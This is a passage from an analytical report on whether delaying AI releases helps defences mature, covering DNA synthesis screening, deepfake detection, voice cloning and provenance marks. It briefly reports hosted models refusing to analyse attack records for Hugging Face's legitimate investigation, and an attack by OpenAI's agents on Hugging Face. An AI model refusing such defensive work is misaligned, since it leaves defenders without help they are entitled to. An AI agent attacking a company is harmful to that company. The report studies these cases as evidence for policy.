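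At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised the three not to distribute their paper. Wittmann and Horvitz had recorded the work in an internal Microsoft report dated 27 October 2023, which Horvitz lists in *The Paraphrase Project* as the framing study for what followed. They then took the problem to people who could fix the screening software. Horvitz describes the aim in Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* as working "quickly and quietly with key stakeholders". The group grew to include the DNA suppliers IDT and Twist Bioscience, several developers of screening software, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

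Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested the software on a much larger scale than in the first experiment. According to heise online's *Study*, they used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science on 2 October 2025, reported that thousands got through.

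By then most of the screening software had improved. The fix took ten months, and three of the four providers deployed it, according to a news summary, Particle News' *Microsoft led study exposes AI biosecurity gap*. Of the 75,000 variants, computer predictions ranked some as most likely to work as toxins or other harmful proteins, and about 3% of those still escaped detection.

Wittmann and colleagues also limited what their publication revealed. IBBIS controls access to the sensitive data and methods through a tiered system, which lets other scientists check the work without making the details public. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* presents this system as a way to balance openness and security.

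The project shows that a few defenders can improve a defence before a threat is widely known. Its preprint appeared in December 2024, about 14 months after the internal report, which left time for a ten-month repair. As with Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, the organisations that learned of the flaw also controlled the software.

However, the researchers withheld a finding rather than a model. The AI tools they had used were already public, so anyone with enough skill could have made the same discovery during those 14 months, and the secrecy would then have stopped protecting people.

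The size of the danger is also uncertain. The researchers made none of the proteins, so their estimates of which variants would be harmful are computer predictions. Many of the designs that passed screening may have been useless, in which case the original weakness was smaller than it appeared. But some of the 3% that still pass may work.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) summarises later tests of the updated software, which found that performance varied between tools and that fragments of redesigned sequences remained hard to detect. The software now recognises altered versions of known dangerous proteins. A scientist who commented for the Science Media Centre said it may also have to predict the danger of proteins that don't exist yet, which is a harder problem.

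### Companies that don't screen

Better screening software has no effect at companies that don't screen. According to IBBIS data that Zakaria and colleagues cite, only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the providers they used. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this mostly to missing rules and cost, not to opposition.

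The true share of orders that companies screen is probably well above one in ten, because the largest companies commonly screen and others may do so without advertising it. China has about 34% of the world's providers and no national screening requirement, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the IGSC.

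Even so, the share of orders screened is a poor measure of protection. A software patch makes a company's own computers safer whatever other companies do. But an attacker who wants DNA can choose the supplier, so nine careful companies may achieve little if a tenth company sells to anyone. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that one provider's failure "can undermine everyone else's work". Careful companies also bear costs and sometimes lose orders to careless ones, so he wants the law to require all of them to screen.

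Partial coverage is still useful if an attacker can't tell which companies would catch an order and report it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out four goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit. The first two are for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The others are policies that leave would-be attackers unsure about the rest, and low costs for legitimate customers.

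The latest independent test of what DNA providers will ship dates from May 2024. Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues placed disguised orders with 38 providers, and 36 supplied DNA from which a person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The 36 included 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested, according to Zakaria and colleagues. Epstein and colleagues' June 2026 review describes no later test of this kind.

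The IGSC called the test misleading. It said that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Zakaria and colleagues say instead that the orders came from a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. If the companies believed they were supplying MIT, the result is weaker evidence of how they would treat a suspicious stranger. But none of the sequences was identical to that of a regulated pathogen, so the companies could have followed their protocol and still supplied the material. This suggests a weakness in the protocol as well as in how companies apply it.

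The test took place two and a half years ago, before the software update. Nobody has publicly repeated it, so it is unclear whether the industry has improved.

### From voluntary checks to law

In December 2006 an advisory board told the US government to tie research funding to the use of DNA suppliers that screen orders. The government instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In 2024 the Biden White House adopted a framework under which researchers with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework.

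*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the requirements were to take effect in two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would have to check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA). From 13 October 2026, they would have to check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for dangerous sequences that a customer had split into shorter pieces.

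On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage began, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues, writing before a replacement appeared, found researchers confused about which rules applied. The White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. It takes full effect in October 2027, so the requirement for suppliers to federally funded scientists to check 50-nucleotide sequences will start about a year later than it would have under the framework that Trump withdrew.

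In return, the new policy is much stricter. Under the old framework, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get orders past them. Suppliers must verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that verified software hasn't approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

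The policy has large gaps, though. It exempts private laboratories and companies that take no federal money, which carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. Suppliers may choose to screen every customer once they have the system in place, but they are not required to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticism from American experts. Esvelt objected that orders shorter than 50 nucleotides are not screened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, though it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out.

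Only Congress can extend the screening duty to the whole American market. The main Senate bill, S. 3741, introduced by Tom Cotton in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA companies screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to pass a screening requirement before the session ended. Major DNA companies also support such a law. By 12 November Congress had passed neither S. 3741 nor a House bill, H.R. 10197. NTI was calling for a combined version early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027. NTI would give the Commerce Department a year after passage to write the rules, so even on this hopeful timetable, binding rules for every supplier would arrive in 2028.

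Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the US measures with those elsewhere. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would go further than the new US policy by binding every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. The United Kingdom has published detailed guidance but doesn't enforce it.

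| Jurisdiction | Measure | Who has to comply | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Federally funded life scientists, and suppliers that want to sell to them | In force by stages until October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 | All companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the country | Before Congress |
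| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | A proposal since December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | In use |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | DNA suppliers | Stalled over other provisions on genetic modification |

American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign companies would follow a US screening rule to keep selling to them. They estimate that a rule for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. But an attacker could still look for a supplier the rule doesn't affect.

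### What extra months would buy

The value of delaying an AI model that could help people make biological weapons depends on which part of the defence is unfinished.

| Task | Start | Finish | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the screening software | October 2023 or later | Before October 2025 | About 10 months of work |
| Make screening a condition of US federal funding | October 2023, when President Biden ordered a framework | October 2027 | 4 years |
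| Require screening throughout the US market | January 2026, when Cotton introduced S. 3741 | 2028 on NTI's timetable | At least 2 years |
| Get more than 80% of the world's providers to screen | Under way | 2030, Sentinel Bio's goal | At least 3 more years |

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 took about nine months, nearly as long as the software update. A delay that long could protect people against a gap in the software if specialists know about the gap and start fixing it at once. The nine weeks between the launch of Glasswing and the release of Fable 5 were only about a fifth of the time the update took.

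The same nine months would achieve little where legislation is slow, unless a rule was about to take effect anyway. In the simple model of delay, each month of waiting protected a few more people, but legal protection increases in steps, as rules take effect. Moving a release from July to August 2027 would gain almost nothing from the American policy, whereas moving it from September to November would put it after the policy takes full effect. A developer waiting for legal protection would do better to aim for such a date than to choose a round number of months.

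Delaying a release also does not make politicians act sooner, and the extra time does not help while their attention is elsewhere. The White House had 90 days to replace the framework and took 18 months. According to ChinaTalk, the administration had largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity, and its interest returned partly because of the summer's AI incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

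Some of the technical work has a similar problem. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop synthesisers essential to their goals for 2030, but as far as they can tell, "not a single person works on this full-time". If they are right, the pace of defence before release (*f* in the earlier model) is close to zero for that task, so no delay would be long enough.

Screening can also become less effective during a delay. In November 2026 Monrad and colleagues wrote that new laboratory techniques meant it was no longer enough to screen only gene-length orders, and that AI agents may have made many current protocols inadequate unless they are patched further. They are working on better software and on checks for shorter sequences, but accept that screening may one day prove less robust than they had hoped. If each advance opens a gap that takes ten months to close, and advances arrive more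 often than every ten months, the software will always be behind. A delay would then help only if it slowed the advances themselves, which one company can't do by holding back one model.

### Defences that take years

Screening will miss some dangerous orders, and people can obtain a pathogen without ordering DNA, so countries also need defences that work after an outbreak begins. Besides stockpiles of protective equipment, Toner suggests vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, and better monitoring of disease. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness.

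Most of these measures take longer to put in place than any delay an AI developer has tried. A vaccine platform is a method that manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new pathogen, but scientists first have to develop it and test it in people, and companies need factories that can make enough doses. A government can order masks within weeks, but stockpiling enough for a whole population takes large purchases over several budgets, and someone has to replace the masks as they age. Disease monitoring requires laboratories, trained staff and agreements to share results, and it is useful only if these stay in place year after year.

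A six-month delay would leave nearly all of this unfinished. It could still help if a government used the time to sign contracts or approve a budget that it would otherwise have postponed, but the protection would come years after the model's release. Governments do not need to wait for an AI company to start, because the same vaccines, masks and monitoring would protect people in a natural pandemic.

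## Deepfakes and cloned voices

Some defences against synthetic media could be finished within a delay of a few months. For example, a bank can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity by changing one of its own rules. Other defences go out of date almost as quickly as people build them.

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they never did. People use deepfakes for fraud, harassment, sexual abuse and political deception. One defence is a detector, which is software that estimates whether AI produced a file. Another is a provenance mark, which records where a file came from. The mark can be a signed record that a camera or AI tool attaches to the file, such as the C2PA standard's Content Credentials, or a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself. A third defence is to change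 procedures so that a convincing fake is less useful. For example, a bank can stop identifying customers by voice, so that cloning a customer's voice doesn't help a criminal get into their account.

### How a detector learns and why it ages

To train a detector, developers collect many real and fake files, label them, and adjust the detector's parameters until its outputs match the labels. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute in London trained two networks this way, one to classify single video frames cropped to the face and another to classify the sequence of frames. Most of the detecting power came from flaws visible in a single frame, not from unnatural movement.

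A detector gives each file a score. Researchers usually summarise its performance as the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. To use the detector, somebody has to choose a threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real files.

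A deepfake detector learns to use anything that separates the fakes from the real files in its training data, often a trace left by the particular generators that made the fakes. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a likely case in a detector sold by their company, BitMind. Many image generators first produce a small compressed version of a picture and then expand it. In one test, BitMind's detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 on every generator of this kind, but only 0.856 on a generator that produces the pixels directly. Miyachi and Uys think the detector partly relies on traces of the expansion step, though they note some exceptions.

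Ordinary file handling can also remove the traces. On another set of images, BitMind's detector scored 0.936 on the originals, 0.855 after compression and 0.799 after shrinking. Social media platforms routinely compress and shrink the pictures people upload.

Richings and colleagues trained a detector on deepfakes of people talking to webcams, then tested it on a newer collection made with techniques from about six months later. It caught 98.7% of the fakes from its own period but only 64.2% of the newer ones. Its AUC, which measures how well it separates real videos from fakes across all thresholds, fell less, from 0.997 to 0.902, so part of the drop came from a threshold that no longer suited the newer videos. About half of the newer fakes were also of a type missing from the older collection, in which software animates a single photograph, so the drop reflects a new kind of fake as well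 as better versions of the old kinds.

When Richings and colleagues trained the same design on the newer videos, it caught 99.2% of the fakes. The newer fakes were still easy to detect with enough examples to train on.

### Tests outside the laboratory

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that deepfake detectors did poorly on files people had encountered online. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users flagged as suspicious during 2024. Most came from social media or from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The AUC of open-source detectors fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, compared with the tests in their original publications.

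Commercial detectors did better. The best classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio correctly, but none reached the 90% that Chandra and colleagues considered a low estimate of trained human analysts' accuracy. The audio result is probably too high, because the people labelling the recordings sometimes used commercial detectors to help.

Chandra and colleagues then retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector improved from an AUC of 0.63 to 0.82, about level with the best commercial product. This suggests that the companies' advantage comes largely from more suitable training data. But the training and test files were from the same year, so the experiment shows that current samples help but gives little evidence of how well the detectors would work on fakes from the next generator.

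That collection is now two years old, and generators and detectors have changed since. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political posts made between 2018 and September 2025. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but all struggled, especially with video. Most of the files were short or low-resolution, unlike the clean material in laboratory collections.

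Tests from 2026 with newer generators produced worse results. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used nine generators to make videos of crises. With thresholds set so that detectors wrongly flagged 5% of real videos, seven detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of videos at random would catch about 5% of the fakes. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve image detectors on 10,000 images from a 2026 benchmark. At the same false-alarm rate, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. The detectors came close to their published results on their original test images, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the failure.

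| Test | Material | Detectors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Suspicious videos from 2024 | Best open-source detector | 0.63, down from 0.96 on its original tests |
| Lin and colleagues | Political posts, 2018–2025 | Best from universities and governments | 0.75 for images, 0.74 for videos |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | AI videos of crises, made for the test | Average of seven | 0.44–0.57, against 0.68–0.99 on public tests |
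| *LAION-Mobile* | Images from a 2026 benchmark | Range of twelve | 0.42–0.62 |

A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real files. *DF26* (2026), another test with recent video generators, found that both people and detectors had a harder time spotting fake videos made from a still image than those made from a written description.

The 2026 tests mostly used published detectors, and companies that keep retraining theirs can do better. BitMind runs a competition in which some participants supply new fakes and others try to detect them. Miyachi and Uys compared successive versions of the resulting detector on media from recent generators. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for videos. The later versions had trained on output from the same families of generators, so the gain shows how much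 current samples help detection. These results come from a company testing its own product.

Even this detector would be hard to use on a large platform. On the videos from *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, it caught only 24% of fakes when its threshold was set to flag 1% of real videos. If a platform received a million videos, 1,000 of them deepfakes, the detector would flag 240 fakes and 9,990 real videos, so about one flagged video in 43 would be fake. The platform could use it to choose videos for human review, but not to remove them automatically.

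Speech is a partial exception. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that a machine detector was right 95.5% of the time in a 2021 study and 94.5% in a 2026 study with many more generators, though its accuracy fell to about 84% on two newer families of speech generator. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* found much larger failures on recordings from the internet, where background music made fakes harder to catch. A bank also has to judge a caller during the call, whereas most detectors analyse a complete recording, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026).

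*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* also tested human listeners. They recognised 71.2% of fakes in 2026, about the same as the 72.9% in 2021. But their accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, because they had become more likely to call any voice fake. Campaigns that only tell people to be suspicious could make this worse, and a politician caught on a real recording can more easily dismiss it as fake.

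### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

Withholding a generator may delay defences against it if detectors need samples of its output. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues made this argument about text in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (May 2019), while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. They had built Grover, a language model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and publication. Readers rated propaganda rewritten by Grover as more trustworthy than the human-written originals (2.42 against 2.19 out of 3).

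Zellers and colleagues also turned Grover into a detector, training it on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. It classified 92% of new articles correctly, compared with 73% for the best alternative they report. They concluded that Grover itself was the best defence against Grover-written articles, and that defenders would have few ways to respond if developers kept generators private.

Their detailed results support a weaker claim. All the figures below are for articles generated by the largest version of Grover, and random guessing would be right half the time.

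| Detector built from | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, a Google language model | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% |

The largest Grover beat the best rival in this table by 21.5 percentage points, but it was more than four times as large. Grover's lead over GPT-2 at equal size was 9.4 points for the medium models and 3.6 for the small ones. More than half of the 21.5-point lead therefore came from using a bigger detector. Zellers and colleagues did not test a rival as large as the full Grover, so they could not show that the generator itself was the best detector at that size.

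OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 is evidence against the general claim. OpenAI built it from RoBERTa, a Facebook language model less than a quarter of GPT-2's size, and in its closing post of November 2019 reported a detection rate of about 95% on text from the full GPT-2 model. That figure isn't directly comparable with Grover's 92%, because the two tests used different kinds of text, but a good detector evidently didn't have to be the generator.

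*Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) repeats the claim that Grover is the best defence against the articles it generates, but cites a study in which neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews.

Samples like those OpenAI published during its delay could have given defenders much of what they needed to prepare for GPT-2 without its weights. Zellers and colleagues tested how well a detector works when a defender has only a few articles from the full Grover model. With 16 to 256 of these articles alone, the detector did little better than guessing. When they added articles from the medium-sized Grover to bring the total to 5,000, accuracy rose to about 78%, and it approached 92% as the share from the full model grew. A detector trained only on Grover's articles and real news also recognised news written by the full GPT-2 with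 96% accuracy.

A developer can help defenders without releasing a model publicly, by giving the weights to a few research groups that train a detector and let anyone submit text to it. Zellers and colleagues first released Grover to researchers. Their experiments are a good reason to give defenders samples and access, but they don't show that everyone else needs the weights too.

Zellers and colleagues had a better argument for publishing Grover, which was that others could build a substitute cheaply. They spent about $25,000 on training and $10,000 on collecting data, which a propaganda agency could easily afford. Withholding Grover would not have stopped such an agency for long, though it might have stopped people with less money or skill.

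### Voice Engine

OpenAI's handling of Voice Engine is the clearest case of a developer asking others to prepare for a model it was withholding. Voice Engine can imitate a person from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published on 29 March 2024, announced that the company would preview the tool but not release it widely. It urged four kinds of preparation:

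- phase out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information;
- explore policies to protect people's voices;
- teach the public what AI can do, including how it can deceive them;
- develop and adopt ways to trace the origin of recordings and videos sooner.

OpenAI was also waiting to learn from small trials and public discussion, which it said would help it decide whether and how to release the tool. But banks could follow its advice before it decided, and without access to the model.

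The delay applied only to custom voices. OpenAI had used the same model to give ChatGPT a voice since September 2023, and to offer developers six preset voices, all based on professional actors, since that November. It could therefore sell much of what the model did while withholding the riskiest use. The delay most hurt people who needed a particular voice. In one trial, doctors used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour.

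OpenAI's public recommendation to banks came late, about 15 months after the company developed Voice Engine in late 2022. OpenAI had been showing the model to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). By the time banks were warned, criminals had access to other voice-cloning tools. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, had already launched a test version of its product and was worth $1.1 billion by January 2024, as Entrepreneur reported. That month, thousands of people in New Hampshire received an automated call with an AI-generated voice, according to GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you*.

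Fraudsters were also using synthetic voices to get past call centres' automated identity checks. CX Today's *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication* attributes this finding to Pindrop, a company that sells protection against such fraud. Withholding Voice Engine may have kept another convenient tool from criminals, but it could not give banks a head start over attackers who already had such a tool.

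Dropping the voice check isn't enough by itself. Pindrop also reports that some fraudsters used a cloned voice to change the email or home address on a customer's account, and could then receive the one-time passwords meant for the customer. A bank that replaces voice recognition with emailed codes remains exposed if its staff will still change an email address for a caller who sounds like the customer.

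OpenAI could only recommend these changes, and some of the businesses affected disagreed. ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024) called the idea of moving away from voice authentication "misguided and incorrect". ValidSoft sells voice authentication, so it had a commercial reason to object, but OpenAI also had an interest in the world being better prepared for its product. A bank that received conflicting advice from two suppliers might reasonably wait for its regulator to decide.

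In June 2024 OpenAI said that Voice Engine was still not widely available and that it would also limit its newer model, GPT-4o, to preset voices. Neither the March post nor the June one names a bank that had agreed to drop voice authentication. OpenAI set no deadline and did not say how many banks would have to act before it released the tool. It had given outsiders a specific task, which most developers don't do when they delay a release, but it had no way to tell when they had done enough.

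### Marks that show where a file came from

Provenance marks are evidence that the maker of a file adds to it, whereas detectors look for flaws in the file. A new generator doesn't make the marks obsolete, but they are useful only if developers add them, platforms keep them and viewers see them.

Content Credentials are easy to lose because the record is attached to the file, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. A watermark in the picture or sound can survive some copying and compression. But Richings and colleagues warn that attackers will learn to remove or imitate watermarks, and that watermarking depends on almost every developer taking part, which they consider unrealistic.

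Open weights make watermarking much weaker. When a company hosts a generator, it can add the watermark on its own computers, so users never receive an unmarked file. Bernardi and colleagues list this as one advantage of hosted access. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the step that adds the mark. If the developer trained the model itself to produce marked output, that person may be able to retrain it to stop. Holding back the weights preserves the watermark only until they are released or a comparable open model appears.

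A missing watermark also proves very little. OpenAI watermarks audio from Voice Engine, which can help trace a recording to that tool, but a recording without the watermark may come from a real person or another cloning service. Lin and colleagues fear that once platforms label AI content, users will trust whatever has no label. Misleading videos made with ordinary editing software would then seem more credible.

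Large platforms have begun to label AI-generated content. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that TikTok claims to have tagged more than 3 billion videos, using Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, its own detection systems and disclosures by the people who posted them. The total doesn't show how many tags depended on a provenance mark, or how many AI videos went unlabelled. Meta adds an "AI Info" label on Facebook and Instagram when it finds a standard signal in the file or the user discloses the use of AI. If the signal was lost in earlier copying and the user doesn't disclose, neither condition is met. These are the companies' own accounts, and they don't establish how often marks survive an upload.

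Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must mark their generators' output in a machine-readable form, though those whose generators were already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to do so, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Businesses that publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. Hamit reports fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and says that by the end of July about 190 companies and organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

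The law will probably increase the number of marked files, but it won't affect every deepfake. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and fraudsters are unlikely to comply with it. Google, which has signed the code, warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people.

### Which defences gain from a delay

A developer that delays a generator can help detection by sending samples to the people who build detectors. They could then have a retrained detector ready on the day of release instead of collecting fakes afterwards. The delay only needs to be long enough to make the samples and retrain the detector, and a longer one adds little. The new detector would also start to become outdated as soon as other developers released new generators. If the developer keeps both the model and its output secret, the delay doesn't help detection.

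Provenance marks can benefit more from a delay. A company can build marking into its own hosted product before launch, and platforms can use the same period to make sure they read and display the mark. But agreeing on a standard and persuading hundreds of companies to use it takes much longer, and the EU needed a law with fixed dates.

Changes to procedures gain the most from a delay, because they work however a fake was made. A bank that stops relying on voices to verify identity is protected against the withheld tool, its substitutes and later generators. Its staff can start the change as soon as they know convincing clones are possible, without the model's weights or samples. The same applies to a company that confirms every urgent payment request by calling the executive back on a known number.

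There may be no one responsible for making the change. The EU gave companies with existing generators four months to start marking their output, with fines for missing the deadline. OpenAI offered banks good advice but delayed its cloning tool without setting a release date. Before any developer released such a tool, a financial regulator could have turned that advice into a deadline for every bank it supervises.

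## Whether defences mature only after wide release

Banks could have stopped accepting customers' voices as proof of identity as soon as they knew that convincing clones were possible, but nobody made them. Critics of delay think this is typical. They argue that people build adequate defences only once a dangerous capability is widely available, so holding back a model merely postpones the harm. If they are right, *f* (the pace of defence before a release relative to its pace afterwards) is zero, and no delay is worthwhile.

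### Who makes the argument

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, comes closest to this view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal to license developers of the most capable models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will do no harm, so a company that has to promise safety must keep the model to itself and offer the public a narrow service. In his view, this leaves the company's staff, and anyone who steals the model or can afford to train another, with far more power than everybody else. Howard wanted specialists in cybersecurity and biological weapons to study threats with full access to the best models, and the public to be able to use their work. "The balance between defending society and empowering society to defend itself is delicate," he wrote. His position was firmer than in his 2019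 post on GPT-2.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a related argument in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He reasoned that if everyone has similar models, governments and large companies can run them on more computers than criminals can, so "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

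Meta advocates openness, but when it returned to open weights in August 2026, it released a weaker model first. According to Fortune (2026), Meta trained this model, Muse Glimmer, to learn from Muse Spark, a larger model that it kept private. Fortune adds that openness could set Meta apart from its rivals and help it win political support. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that Meta also planned to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark within weeks.

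OpenAI defends more gradual exposure, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases a series of models, studies how people use each one and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says this will also "give society time to adapt to changes". In April 2026, Altman wrote in *Our principles* that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". He also said he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which leaves room for delay.

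Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University want governments to concentrate on resilience. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they say open model releases would increase it, but recommend caution because such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They have since become more favourable to short delays. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run", and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They still oppose restriction as a lasting policy because adversaries can match the best models within months.

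These positions call for different kinds of release. Howard and Zuckerberg wanted developers to publish weights, OpenAI mostly offers hosted access, and much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend needs no release. The claim that defences mature only after wide release also combines several reasons why defenders might be late. For some of those reasons, a sample, a warning or a deadline would work as well as a public release.

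### Samples, tools and the Hugging Face attack

Some defenders need to see examples of the threat, but a developer can supply these without releasing the model, as OpenAI did during the GPT-2 delay. The Microsoft researchers who tested DNA screening software likewise gave its developers redesigned sequences in private. But laboratory samples include only what the developer thought of producing. Criminals will edit, compress and combine fakes in other ways, so defenders learn some things only from files in circulation.

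Other defenders need the model itself. For Mozilla, private access through Project Glasswing was enough. Toner's proposal to build the best models into security software would extend the benefit to customers who had never used the models. She also considers the argument that defenders could always stay a generation ahead, for example by using a GPT-6-level model against attackers with a GPT-5-level one. She thinks this could partly work in some cases, but only as part of a broader effort.

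Private access doesn't help defenders if the developer leaves them out or its safeguards block their legitimate requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, but hosted models refused to analyse the attack records. Such records can contain the attacker's commands, and a safety filter can't easily distinguish an investigator's request from a criminal's. Hugging Face finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines.

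The case shows that safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work, and that a company under attack may benefit from a model it controls. It doesn't show how often other companies face such refusals, or how much harm the delay would have done if no open model had been available. Hugging Face also had the skills and equipment to run a model itself, which a small hospital may lack.

Hugging Face used a model that was already public, and it was good enough for the job, so the case also doesn't show that developers need to publish their most capable models. Commey points out that a model that is an adequate substitute for one task, such as finding flaws, may not be adequate for another, such as reconstructing an attack. A developer could also relax the relevant safeguards for approved incident responders. It would have to approve them before the attack, because a company that is losing data can't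 wait a week for an exception.

### Pressure to act

Defenders sometimes have everything they need and still do nothing until somebody forces them. The best measurement of this effect comes from software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates the response to software flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated how a vendor's chance of releasing a patch changed once a flaw became public, accounting for other influences such as the flaw's severity.

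Disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If a vendor had the same chance every day of patching a secret flaw and took 100 days on average, publication would cut that to about 40 days. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and that open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. The main result held in a second dataset.

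This is good evidence that exposure speeds up defence, but exposure here meant describing one flaw in a product whose vendor could fix it. Nobody had to release a tool for finding or exploiting flaws. The study measured how soon vendors released patches, and attackers can read disclosures too, so it doesn't show that publication reduced the number of attacks.

A deadline can create some of the same pressure while the details are still secret. CERT usually told the vendor about a flaw and published it after 45 days, so the vendor knew when customers would find out. Banks had no deadline for dropping voice authentication, so their inaction is weak evidence that only wide release would have made them act.

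### Repairs made before the danger arrived

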